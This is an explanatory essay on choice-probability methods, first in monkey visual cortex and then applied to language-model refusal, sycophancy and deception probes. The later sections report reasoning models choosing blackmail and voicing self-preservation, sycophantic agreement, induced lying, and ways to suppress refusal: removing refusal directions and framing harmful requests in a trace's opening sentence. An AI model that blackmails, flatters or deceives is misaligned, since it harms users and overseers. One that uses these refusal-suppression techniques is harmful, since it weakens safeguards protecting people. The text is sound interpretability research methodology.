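C_k = (Σw)_k / (σ_k √(wᵀΣw))

In *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, Haefner and colleagues (2013) worked out how choice probabilities relate to neurons' weights, assuming that the sensory neurons drive the decision and that both choices are equally likely. A neuron's link to the choice depends on its own weight and on the weights of all the neurons it is correlated with.

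Suppose two neurons each have variance 1 and a noise correlation of 0.6, and the brain reads only the first, so the readout weights are w = (1, 0). Then Σw = (1, 0.6), so the second neuron has a choice correlation of 0.6 and a choice probability of about 0.77, even though the brain doesn't read it.

A choice correlation can also have the opposite sign from the neuron's weight. In the two-feature example at ρ = 0.9, the best readout is (1.1, −0.8). If the brain used these weights, the choice correlations would be 0.74 and 0.37, so the second neuron would tend to fire more before one choice even though its firing pushes the decision toward the other. Haufe and colleagues also multiply by Σ to turn a classifier's filter into a pattern. Choice correlations are the pattern for the brain's filter, rescaled by each neuron's variability, and like any pattern they are a poor guide to individual weights.

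In large populations, a neuron's own weight contributes almost nothing to its choice correlation. If the brain averages 10,000 independent neurons with equal variance, each has a choice correlation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01 and a choice probability of 0.505, which would be nearly impossible to detect. If every pair also has a noise correlation of 0.1, the choice correlation rises to 0.32 and the choice probability to 0.64. Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, describe how this dependence on noise correlations led some researchers to suspect that choice probabilities contain no useful information about decoding. The formula of Haefner and colleagues still includes the weights w, so choice probabilities may still contain some of that information.

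### Recovering the weights

In principle, one can solve for the weights w. Multiplying each choice correlation by the neuron's standard deviation gives Σw up to scale, and multiplying that by Σ⁻¹ gives w. This requires knowing Σ, the full noise covariance of the neurons that the brain reads, including those in other areas.

Small measurement errors are a serious problem here too. Suppose two neurons each have variance 1, their noise correlation is 0.9, and the brain reads only the first. The true choice correlations are 1 and 0.9. If the experimenter measures the second choice correlation as 0.95, the estimated weights are proportional to (0.76, 0.26), and the unread neuron seems to have about a third of the first neuron's influence.

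*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* proposes estimating only the part of the readout that lies along the few noisiest directions. It argues that these directions must matter because choice correlations are measurable, whereas a decoder relying mainly on less noisy directions would pass on too little of each neuron's variation to produce measurable ones. The result still depends on assumptions about the noise. When the paper combined choice correlations with the effects of inactivating two areas involved in sensing self-motion, the data fitted both an account in which the brain gives the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) too much weight and one in which it gives VIP too little.

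In another experiment, monkeys judged their direction of movement from vision, the sense of balance, or both. Some neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) prefer rightward movement by one sense and leftward by the other. During purely visual trials, these neurons tended to fire more before choices against their visual preference. A model with suitable noise correlations explained this by assuming that the brain reads these neurons according to their balance preference. But Macke and Nienborg (2019), in *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex*, point out that when a later experiment stimulated sites with such reversed choice signals, the monkeys' choices shifted toward the visual preference. If those sites contained the same kind of neuron, the weights inferred from choice signals had the wrong sign.

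### A test that needs no covariance matrix

It is much easier to test whether the brain's weights are optimal than to find out what they are. The optimal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, where f′ contains the neurons' slopes. Then Σw is proportional to f′, the covariance cancels, and

C_k = (f′_k / σ_k) / √(f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′) = ϑ / ϑ_k

Here ϑ is the animal's discrimination threshold, the smallest change in the stimulus it can reliably detect, and ϑ_k = σ_k / f′_k is the threshold of an observer who sees only neuron k. A neuron whose threshold is ten times the animal's should have a choice correlation of 0.1 and a choice probability of about 0.545. An experimenter can check this by recording one neuron at a time.

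Pitkow and colleagues (2015), in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, applied the test to monkeys judging their heading. Choice correlations in MSTd and in two groups of nuclei below the cortex were consistent with nearly optimal decoding of neurons with information-limiting correlations. Area VIP had particularly large choice correlations but did not appear to influence the behavior.

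Passing the test is weaker evidence about individual weights than it may seem. With jitter in the noise, Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ, and any unbiased decoder satisfies f′ᵀw = 1. Therefore

Σw = Σ₀w + ε f′

If the jitter term dominates, choice correlations follow f′ almost regardless of which weights w the brain uses. Decoding is then close to optimal for almost any w, because unavoidable jitter causes most of the error. The test can therefore show that the animal extracts nearly all the available information, but not which weights it uses to do so.

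### Two monkeys and two tasks

Under optimal decoding, a neuron's relationship with the choice should have the same sign as its tuning. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024) tested this in visual areas V1 and V2 in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*. They estimated each neuron's relationship with the choice once from differences between stimuli and once from an ambiguous stimulus condition alone.

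Two macaques looked at computer-generated textures that ranged in naturalness from 0 to 1. At 1, a texture shared many statistics with a photograph of a natural surface, and at 0 it shared only the photograph's spatial frequencies and looked like noise. The researchers showed a texture between these extremes for half a second while recording one neuron. The monkey then looked toward one of two targets to report which extreme the texture resembled more. At naturalness 0.5, the researchers rewarded the choices at random.

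For each neuron, logistic regression predicted the monkey's choice from the spike count. The within-condition slope came only from trials at 0.5, and the across-condition slope came from all the others. Because the monkeys performed well, the across-condition slope mostly reflects how the stimulus drives both the neuron and the choice. If the neurons inform the decision, both slopes should usually have the same sign.

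The team had earlier recorded from the same areas in the same monkeys while the animals judged the orientation of a grating (Goris, Ziemba and colleagues, 2017, *Dissociation of Choice Formation and Choice-Correlated Activity in Macaque Visual Cortex*). The comparison between tasks therefore uses the same animals but separately recorded neurons. The table gives the correlation between the two slopes across neurons. It also gives the average within-condition slope, calculated after reversing the sign for neurons with a negative across-condition slope.

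| | Texture task | Orientation task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monkey 1, correlation between slopes | 0.20 | −0.26 |
| Monkey 2, correlation between slopes | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Monkey 1, average aligned slope | 0.12 | −0.44 |
| Monkey 2, average aligned slope | 0.03 | 0.01 |

All four values for monkey 1 differed significantly from zero, and none did for monkey 2. In the texture task, monkey 1's neurons tended to predict choices in the direction of their tuning. In the orientation task they tended to predict the opposite choice, even though these neurons were much more sensitive to the stimulus. The change between tasks in monkey 1 was highly significant. The difference between the two monkeys in the texture task was not quite significant (p = 0.09), so the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests.

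Different textures with the same naturalness are different pictures, so some of the variation within the ambiguous condition could have come from the images themselves. Ziemba and colleagues therefore repeated the choice-probability analysis using only repeats of the same picture that had led to different choices. The average choice probabilities were 0.54 in V1 and 0.53 in V2 for monkey 1, and 0.50 and 0.52 for monkey 2. The V2 result for monkey 2 just reached significance, but the overall pattern was similar to the original.

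These values are about as large as optimal decoding would predict, but the areas are not in the predicted order. The average V1 neuron was 18 times less sensitive to naturalness than the monkeys, and the average V2 neuron was 10 times less sensitive. A rough calculation with Pitkow and colleagues' formula gives expected choice probabilities near 0.525 in V1 and 0.545 in V2. In monkey 1, choice probabilities were at least as high in V1 as in V2. Within V2, a neuron's sensitivity was unrelated to its choice probability in either animal (correlations of −0.02 and −0.01).

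Ziemba and colleagues conclude that choice-related activity is not a reliable sign that a group of neurons takes part in a decision. They suggest that much of it is feedback to sensory areas from elsewhere in the brain, and that this feedback may reflect things that have little to do with forming the decision.

The reversed signs don't prove this, because a purely feedforward brain could produce them by decoding suboptimally. If two neurons have the same tuning but a noise correlation of −0.5, and the brain reads only the first, the second has a choice correlation of −0.5. The reversal does rule out an optimal feedforward readout in monkey 1's orientation task. An experimenter who inferred each neuron's role from differences between stimuli would have reached the opposite conclusions from one who used only the ambiguous stimulus.

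### Feedback and shared causes

Macke and Nienborg describe how a neuron can become correlated with a choice. The neuron may influence the choice, the choice may influence the neuron through feedback, each may influence the other, or a third factor may influence both. Recording more trials does not show which explanation is correct, because "neuron causes choice" and "choice causes neuron" can produce exactly the same joint distribution.

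Timing offers some evidence about whether this activity reflects feedback or a feedforward contribution, since feedback usually arrives later. In the texture task, choice probability in monkey 1's V1 stayed near chance for the first 300 milliseconds and peaked just before the picture disappeared, which suggests feedback. In V2 it rose early and peaked at about 150 milliseconds, which fits a feedforward contribution better. Neurons that receive feedback may still help cause the decision. In the models that Macke and Nienborg discuss, a developing decision strengthens the sensory activity that supports it, and this activity continues to influence the decision until the animal commits to a choice, after which any further feedback is only a consequence of the decision.

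General alertness is a less likely explanation when the animal must choose between two features, because it would raise the activity of neurons preferring "up" and neurons preferring "down" together. Their choice correlations would then have opposite signs and cancel on average. Slow drifts also explain little in one experiment that Macke and Nienborg review, where the correlation between activity and choice stayed about the same size after the effect of earlier trials was removed.

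Some studies have identified more specific shared causes. *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex* (Laamerad, Liu and Pack, 2024) found that neurons in the motion area MT fired more on trials when the monkey reported its decision by looking toward the part of the screen those neurons respond to. Part of their choice probability therefore came from the eye movement used to answer. *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations* (Rabinowitz, Goris and colleagues, 2015) modeled 50 to 130 units at a time in area V4 during repeats of an identical grating. A few fluctuating signals, each scaling the responses of many neurons together, improved the model's predictions twice as much as information about where the monkey had been told to attend. These signals reflected the reward on the previous trial and predicted the monkey's later behavior.

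Some choice-related activity persists when the local neurons are silenced and cannot influence the decision. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, silenced spiking at their recording sites and measured the remaining, slower electrical field. Choice probability in the field's 70–150 Hz band fell from 0.521 to chance, but at 30–70 Hz it was 0.526 before silencing and 0.521 after.

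How well activity predicts behavior also depends on how close it is to the motor output. In *Much higher covariation with foveation timing by superior colliculus*, Trottenberg, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded from V1 and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that drives eye movements, while monkeys looked at light or dark spots. When the spot stayed the same, stronger visual responses in the colliculus went with faster eye movements (a median correlation of −0.15 with reaction time). In V1, the correlations were practically zero, even though its neurons responded strongly to the spots. A decoder built to predict behavior could therefore give V1 no weight, although V1 provides most of the colliculus's visual input.

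*Reassessing Choice Probability* (Pletenev, Born and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of the subject, provides more support for choice probability than Ziemba and colleagues' experiment does. It analyzed 150 estimates from 59 macaque studies, and its co-authors include Goris, Haefner and Ziemba. More sensitive neurons tended to have higher choice probabilities, both within and across studies. After adjusting for sensitivity, the values were very consistent across tasks and brain areas, although they were smaller in V1 and larger when the stimulus could flip between two interpretations. Choice probability also depended on how long the stimulus lasted, which is evidence against strictly feedforward models. The survey therefore shows a real pattern across many animals, but an experiment with two monkeys may not be enough to detect it, and the pattern does not establish whether the neural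 activity influences the decision or the decision influences the activity.

### Decoders fitted to the monkey's choices

An experimenter can train a decoder on a population of neurons to predict the animal's behavior and compare it with a decoder trained to predict the stimulus. In *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability*, Ni, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this comparison to investigate why animals often perform better when the average noise correlation in visual cortex is lower. In theory this average should hardly matter, because a decoder can cancel shared fluctuations.

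Two monkeys watched a pair of striped patches flash on and off until one patch changed orientation by one of five amounts. They earned a reward for looking at the patch that changed. A cue correctly indicated which patch would change on 80% of trials. The researchers recorded an average of 39 units a day in V4 of one monkey and 19 in the other. They trained two linear decoders on responses to the middle-sized change and to the original orientation just before it.

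Ni and colleagues trained the "specific decoder" to tell the changed orientation from the original, and the "monkey's decoder" to tell responses followed by an eye movement from responses that were not. They then tested both decoders on identifying the orientation in trials left out of training, and correlated each decoder's accuracy with the average noise correlation, using separate data points for the cued and uncued conditions on each day.

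| | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monkey's decoder | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| Specific decoder | −0.07 | 0.13 |

The monkey's decoder did worse when neurons were more correlated. The specific decoder showed no reliable relationship, and this difference between the decoders was significant in both animals. Attention also changed the accuracy of the monkey's decoder much more than that of the specific decoder. The relationships are modest, since a correlation of −0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variance.

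Their explanation, the general-decoder hypothesis, is that animals use one set of weights that works tolerably for any stimulus they might meet, instead of computing new weights for every discrimination. Suppose two V4 neurons both prefer vertical lines and the color red. If both fire strongly, the stimulus may be vertical, red, or both, so a general decoder has to take all of their tuning into account. Noise correlations also depend on how similar two neurons' tuning is across all features. A general decoder's weights would therefore depend on the same properties as the shared noise, and the decoder could not easily avoid that noise.

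For example, subtracting the activity of one half of the neurons from that of the other cancels a shared fluctuation, but it would also hide any change in the stimulus that raises activity in all of them together.

Five orientations are too few to test a fully general decoder, so Ni and colleagues built a model of V1 and V4 with connected excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The model takes images as input, and its wiring produces both the tuning and the noise correlations, so an experimenter can't adjust one independently of the other. In the model, attention excites the inhibitory neurons in V4 and strengthens the input from V1, which lowers noise correlations as in the recordings.

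They had two decoders distinguish the same two orientations. The specific decoder used weights chosen for those two, and the general decoder used weights derived from responses to every orientation. Attention improved the general decoder much more than the specific one, as it had the monkey's decoder, and the general decoder's performance was also more closely related to the average noise correlation. Shuffling the model's trials to remove the correlations nearly eliminated this difference between the decoders.

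The recordings support a weaker version of the claim. Ni and colleagues trained further decoders to separate the original orientation from one, two, three or four different changes. Decoders trained on more changes followed the accuracy of the monkey's decoder more closely from day to day and better predicted the monkey's choices on individual trials.

Fluctuations shared across neurons could be a competing explanation. The monkey's decoder was trained on responses to both the original and the changed orientation, so the stimulus was not fixed. Since the monkey had not yet moved its eyes when the original appeared, the labels for the two decoders differed mainly on changes that the monkey missed. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that shared signals in V4 predict behavior in a very similar task. If such a signal is low when the monkey is inattentive, misses will coincide with weak responses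 across many neurons. A decoder trained on hits and misses will then give weight to the shared signal even if the monkey's brain does not use it.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory somewhat supports a fixed readout. The researchers trained the monkey's decoder in one attention condition and tested it in the other. Accuracy was still higher when the monkey attended, which suggests that attention changes the activity rather than the weights. But Ni and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out other reasons why the monkey's decoder is suboptimal, and they tested only one stimulus feature.

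### Information that reaches the choice

A neuron can carry information about the stimulus and also predict the choice without passing any stimulus information to the choice. Suppose its firing rate identifies which of two stimuli appeared, and the timing of its spikes independently predicts which way the animal will turn. If the animal ignores the stimulus and turns at random, the response contains one bit about the stimulus and one bit about the choice (a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely), but the two bits have no information in common.

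In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) define the neural code as the features of activity that carry sensory information the animal uses to choose its behavior. They argue that researchers should look for this overlap between sensory information and the information used for choice. In the example, the overlap is zero. It would be one bit if the animal's choices followed the stimulus perfectly and the firing rate identified the stimulus.

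Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, turned this idea into a measure called intersection information. The experimenter estimates how often each combination of stimulus, response and choice occurs across trials. As *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* (2024) explains, the calculation takes the smaller of two quantities: the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response share, and the information about the stimulus that the choice and the response share. Taking the smaller ensures, for instance, that a response unrelated to the stimulus scores zero, however well it predicts the choice.

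Intersection information excludes activity that reflects only a bias or a planned movement, but it does not exclude feedback about the decision. Suppose an animal identifies two equally common stimuli correctly 80% of the time. Its choices then carry 0.28 bits of information about the stimulus, which is the upper limit on any neuron's intersection information. A neuron that received an exact copy of the decision but had no influence on it would reach this limit. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues therefore propose combining the measure with interventions on neural activity.

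Analyzing the stimulus and the choice together can also change whether noise correlations seem harmful. In *Correlations enhance the behavioral readout of neural population activity in association cortex*, Valente and colleagues (2021) imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of mice during two discrimination tasks. They found the pattern mentioned earlier, in which correlations reduce information but are higher on correct trials. The animals' choices depended on both how much information the population carried and how consistent that information was across neurons and over time. Correlations increased this consistency, and the benefit for the choice outweighed the lost information.

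In a toy example of this, three groups of neurons each indicate the correct stimulus on 70% of trials. The animal follows them when all three agree and guesses when they don't.

| | Independent groups | Correlated groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree and are right | 34.3% | 52.2% |
| All three agree and are wrong | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| The groups disagree | 63.0% | 31.5% |
| Best decoder (majority vote) correct | 78.4% | 74.2% |
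| Animal correct | 65.8% | 67.9% |

In the correlated case, a shared fluctuation makes all three groups agree on half of the trials, though each group is still right 70% of the time. An outside decoder becomes less accurate because the groups repeat one another's errors, while the animal becomes more accurate because it has to guess less often.

The mouse results are correlational, so a factor such as engagement could have raised both the correlations and the share of correct choices. But if the proposed explanation is right, removing the correlations would make the stimulus easier for an experimenter to decode and harder for the mouse to act on.

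## Repeated samples from one prompt in language models

A researcher can study choice-related variation in a language model by sampling many replies to one exact prompt and comparing the refusals with the answers. The main difficulty is that activations measured after a reply has begun may reflect a refusal the model has already started to write.

### Subtracting each prompt's average

The researcher first finds prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, then samples, say, 50 rollouts of each. A judge, usually another language model, labels each rollout as a refusal or an answer. The researcher runs the saved texts through the model again to record activations at a chosen token, subtracts each prompt's average activation, and tests how the remaining differences relate to whether the model refused.

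Let x_ir be the activation in rollout r of prompt i, and let y_ir be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Let x̄_i be the prompt's average activation and p_i its refusal rate. The centered estimate of the difference between refusing and answering is

δ_within = Σ (y_ir − p_i)(x_ir − x̄_i) / Σ (y_ir − p_i)²

where both sums run over all rollouts of all prompts. This equals a weighted average of the differences of means within each prompt, with weights n_i p_i(1 − p_i) for n_i rollouts. A prompt that the model always refuses gets no weight, and a prompt with a 50% refusal rate gets 2.8 times the weight of one at 10%.

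If the researcher skips the centering and subtracts the average over all answers from the average over all refusals, the result is

δ_pooled = s δ_within + (1 − s) b

Here s is the share of outcome variance that lies within prompts, and b is the slope of the prompts' average activations on their refusal rates. The formula follows from the law of total covariance.

Suppose there are two prompts with ten rollouts each. The first coordinate tracks the topic, and the second varies between rollouts.

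| | Refusals | Activation when refusing | Activation when answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A | 8 of 10 | (5, 2) | (5, 0) |
| Prompt B | 2 of 10 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |

The pooled difference is (2.4, 2), which includes a large topic component because most of the refusals come from prompt A. The centered estimate is (0, 2). Centering only the activations and then taking an ordinary difference of means gives (0, 1.28), which has the right direction but only s = 0.64 times the right length.

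A readout also needs to be tested within prompts, by comparing each refusal only with answers to the same prompt. This comparison gives the counterpart of choice probability. In the example, the topic coordinate predicts refusal with an AUROC of 0.80 over all 20 rollouts but 0.50 within either prompt.

### How much the reasoning settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much a reasoning model's chain of thought, or trace, determines whether it will refuse. For this analysis, they added 500 borderline prompts to their main set, for a total of 2,446. A judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For each prompt, they compared the standard deviation of the scores across all answers (up to 25) with the standard deviation across the five answers that followed a single trace.

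| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average compliance score | 0.621 | 0.645 | 0.484 | 0.228 |
| Average spread given the prompt | 0.212 | 0.230 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Average spread given the prompt and trace | 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.003 |

The model samples traces at random and nothing else differs between rollouts of a prompt, so repeated sampling is a randomized experiment. If answers sampled from the same trace agree more than chance would produce, the text of the trace must influence the outcome.

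The size of the drop is harder to interpret, since small samples shrink the standard deviation. If 24 of 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.20 over all 25 but averages 0.08 within the five traces, whether or not the trace matters. This probably explains some of the roughly 40% to 50% reduction in the first three models. The drop in GPT-OSS-20B, to a fifteenth of the original value, is much larger than this effect would produce. The score also depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, so part of the spread comes from differences in answer quality.

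The best evidence comes from some individual prompts where the spread was at least 0.43 overall but at most 0.03 within traces. On these prompts, nearly all the answers after one trace agreed, while different traces led to opposite outcomes. If the trace had no effect on a prompt with a 50% refusal rate, all five answers after a trace would agree one time in 16, and this would happen for all five traces about one time in a million.

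Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a small spread across repeated samples from one prompt does not show that the model decided before reasoning. The model could also decide during the trace and reach the same conclusion every time.

### Finding the decisive sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 of these high-variance prompts each for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each trace after every sentence and sampled ten new completions from each cut. The spread of outcomes fell sharply near the start of the trace in the Llama model, often after one sentence, but gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

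They also tested opening sentences alone, with 15 completions for each. For one request, an opening that treated the request as the model's own problem to work out led to an average compliance score of 0.98, while one that described someone else asking for it led to 0.00. The same two openings scored 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another model trained on outputs of the same larger model. But this framing doesn't reliably produce compliance, since another opening that treated the same request as a problem scored only 0.18.

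These prompts are a selected group on which the trace was already known to matter, so the results don't show where decisions form on ordinary harmful requests. The two models differ in both size and training, and either difference could explain why one settles earlier.

Ten completions at each cut give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points, so a jump of 20 points between neighboring sentences could easily be chance. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens that abruptly changed the likely final answer in GPT-3.5. *Forking Fast* (2026) addresses how many samples it takes to support such a claim. With enough resampling, the distribution of outcomes stays flat or drifts slowly over most of the text and changes suddenly at a few points, whereas too few samples make it look jagged.

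### Rollouts pooled across prompts

Sampling many rollouts per prompt does not by itself produce a within-prompt contrast. Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from the traces. They labeled a trace as refusing if all five of its answers scored below 0.2, and as complying if all five scored above 0.8. They averaged the activations over every token of each trace, then took the difference between the two groups' means.

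A prompt whose five traces all led to refusal contributes five vectors to one group and none to the other. The contrast therefore corresponds to δ_pooled and includes any differences between prompts the model usually refuses and prompts it usually answers. If every compliance score were 0 or 1, the averages in the table would imply that s is between 0.19 and 0.45 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and between 0.01 and 0.13 for GPT-OSS-20B. Differences between prompts would then account for most of the variance in outcomes.

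The direction from the traces had a fairly low cosine similarity with one computed from the end of the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal, but it could also reflect the difference between template tokens and reasoning text. Removing a refusal direction made all four models refuse less, with some loss of general ability.

A centered version would use only prompts that produced both refusing and complying traces, and would subtract each prompt's average activation. It would also need to use an activation from before the outcome was settled instead of the average over the whole trace.

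Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used repeated samples to get a better label for each prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity ten times each, then grouped the questions by whether the model never refused, refused one to five times, or refused more often. Near the end of the prompt, activations were more closely aligned with a refusal direction in groups with higher refusal rates. This was still a comparison between prompts.

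### Correlating features with outcomes in CorrSteer

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) select sparse autoencoder features by correlating each feature's highest value over a response's generated tokens with a score for that response, such as whether the model refused a request from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They keep the most positively correlated feature, either overall or in each layer. To steer the model, they add the feature's direction to the model's activations, scaled by the feature's average value on successful responses.

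The method computes correlations across the prompts in a dataset, without subtracting each prompt's average. A feature that responds to weapons would score well if the model refused requests about weapons more often than other harmful requests, even if the feature never differed between a refusal and an answer to the same request.

Taking a feature's highest value over the whole response is also a problem because a feature that responds to an apology will be high in nearly every refusal. Cho and colleagues expect features active during generation to be more likely to cause the output than features of the prompt. They tested their selection by steering with one feature per layer, which raised Gemma 2 2B's refusals on HarmBench from 44.6% to 67.5%. But adding an apology feature could make a model refuse even if that feature normally plays no part in deciding whether to refuse.

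On Llama 3.1 8B, refusals rose from 0.7% to 17.9%. These percentages fit a test set of 280 prompts, which under the paper's split would leave about 108 for choosing features. If the model refused those at the same 0.7% rate, there would have been only about one refusal to correlate features with. On XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 87.3% in Gemma and fell from 61.3% to 58.4% in Llama. Cho and colleagues attribute the limited gains to the method's fixed vector, which can't distinguish harmful requests from benign ones.

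### Activations after the decision

Suppose a chat model begins half of its replies to a prompt with "Sorry" and the other half with "Sure". A probe on the first generated token can separate refusals from answers perfectly, even in an untrained network, because it only has to distinguish the two words. Attention carries this information forward into later activations. This resembles feedback in visual cortex, where activity may reflect a decision without having contributed to it.

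The activation just before "Sorry" appears can also be misleading. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and decoded each layer's most likely next word. "Sorry" was the top prediction in none of them at layer 18 of 28, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23. A late-layer feature that predicts refusal at this position may therefore represent only the next word. The paper notes that its method does not identify a causal decision point.

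We can define how much of the decision remains open at a given token. Let p_t be the probability of refusal given the prompt and the first t generated tokens, and p₀ the probability given the prompt alone. Across rollouts of one prompt,

p₀(1 − p₀) = Var(p_t) + E[p_t(1 − p_t)]

The variance of p_t is the part of the outcome's variance that the text so far explains, and the other term is the part that remains unexplained. Suppose p₀ is 0.5, and after ten tokens half of the rollouts have a refusal probability of 0.7 and half have 0.3. The variance of p_t is then 0.04 out of a total of 0.25, so the first ten tokens explain 16% of the variance in the outcome.

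No probe can predict the outcome better than p_t does, because the text so far determines the activation and the remaining tokens are still random. In this example the highest possible AUROC is 0.70. If a probe reaches an AUROC of nearly 1 within a prompt, the text must already have almost settled the outcome.

Activations at the last prompt token are free of leakage but identical across rollouts of the same prompt, so they can only support comparisons between prompts. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) makes such a comparison, using a difference of means at the last token before the reasoning to predict a model's final yes-or-no answer.

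A within-prompt comparison should use a token in the reasoning from which new completions still lead to both outcomes, say 20% to 80% refusals. The researcher can relate the activation at that token to p_t, the refusal probability estimated from those completions, which has less random error than the outcome of one rollout. Chat models without a reasoning trace may have no suitable token, because their first few words often determine the outcome.

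The position measured within a trace also matters. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) applied a refusal probe at every token and found that in reasoning models with poor safety scores, the probe's score dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. Averaging over the whole trace would hide the drop in the models with poor safety scores.

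### Replacing text

Resampling a model's output from just before a sentence and from just after it tests whether adding that sentence changes the outcome. To find out what in the sentence matters, a researcher has to replace it with something else, and the replacement can distort the result.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied scenarios where reasoning models sometimes choose blackmail or whistleblowing. They compared ways of inserting sentences that express ideas such as doubt or an ethical concern into a model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had little effect on the final behavior. When they instead sampled many continuations from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some eliminated the behavior. A null result from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence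 that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

A model may also repeat a deleted idea later in the trace. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them completely hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

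Copying part of a model's reasoning from one prompt to another tests how much of the first prompt's influence passes through the reasoning. Macar and colleagues did this with 40 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they took a trace that a model had written after seeing a hint toward a wrong answer, but that never mentioned the hint. They copied the trace's first few sentences into the same question without the hint and sampled 100 completions. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence was decisive. Copying reasoning between two versions of a request could similarly show how much of the wording's effect on refusal passes through the trace.

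These experiments identify causes in the text but not which feature of the activations carries the effect, because changing one sentence changes many features at once.

### Studies of refusal, sycophancy and deception

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full within-prompt design in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They put one harmful request inside a fixed jailbreak text, sampled 100 replies from each of three models at temperature 0.8, and had a judge label each reply as complying or refusing. They then trained probes on activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth generated tokens.

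The probes predicted the outcome well in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and less well in Mistral-7B, where the outcomes were imbalanced. The signal was strongest in late layers of Llama and in early to middle layers of Gemma. In an earlier experiment across many prompts and jailbreak texts, the same team had found no internal measure that reliably separated complying runs from refusing runs.

Every run used the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot explain these results, but differences in the sampled words might. Even the first position comes after one word of the reply, and a classifier given only the words might perform just as well. Results from one prompt also can't show whether the same direction would work on another prompt.

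*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studies sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer. Duszenko gave four reasoning models science questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and sampled 20 completions before and after each sentence of the reasoning. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the rate of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. Compared with 50% for guessing, probes were 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% accurate at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning.

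The labels come from comparisons within one conversation, but the probes pool sentences from many conversations without centering. A classifier using only word frequencies was also a strong competitor in most of the models:

| | Activation probe | Words only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
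| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Only the Llama model gives clear evidence of information beyond the vocabulary. This comparison used a lower threshold of 20 points for an anchor. With 20 completions on each side, the standard error of a change can be as large as 16 points, so some of these anchors are probably noise.

Research on deception shows how much prompt differences can confound a probe. Researchers often obtain lies by telling the model to lie and true statements by telling it to be honest. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of these instructions explained about 71% of the variance in probe performance in each of two models, while the choice of response tokens explained less than 1%.

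*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a dataset in which every true response came from the default system prompt and every false one from a prompt for a persona that denies facts. The paper's new probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, but classifying by the system prompt alone would have scored 1. A control used the same persona prompt for both true and false responses. On Gemma 4, one existing probe scored almost perfectly on three other tests for confounds but 0.17 on this control, so it usually ranked false answers above true ones.

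The shared prompt removes one confound but adds another, because a true answer under the persona prompt disobeys the instruction and the model is less likely to produce it. A probe could fail because it tracks obedience or likelihood instead of truth. Sampling both true and false answers from one unchanged prompt would avoid inserting unlikely text, if the model produced enough of each.

### Few prompts, near the boundary

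Most prompts lead to the same outcome every time. Larsen found that the models consistently refused most of his harmful prompts. Gautam and colleagues had to leave out models that produced mostly one outcome. In a study of hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues found only eight prompts with variable answers. A prompt with a 5% refusal rate would need about 200 rollouts to yield ten refusals.

Raising the temperature produces more mixed prompts. In Larsen's data, 5% to 12% of prompts changed outcome across seeds at temperature 0, compared with up to 24% at temperature 1.0. But the extra rollouts at a higher temperature contain words that the model would rarely choose at its usual setting.

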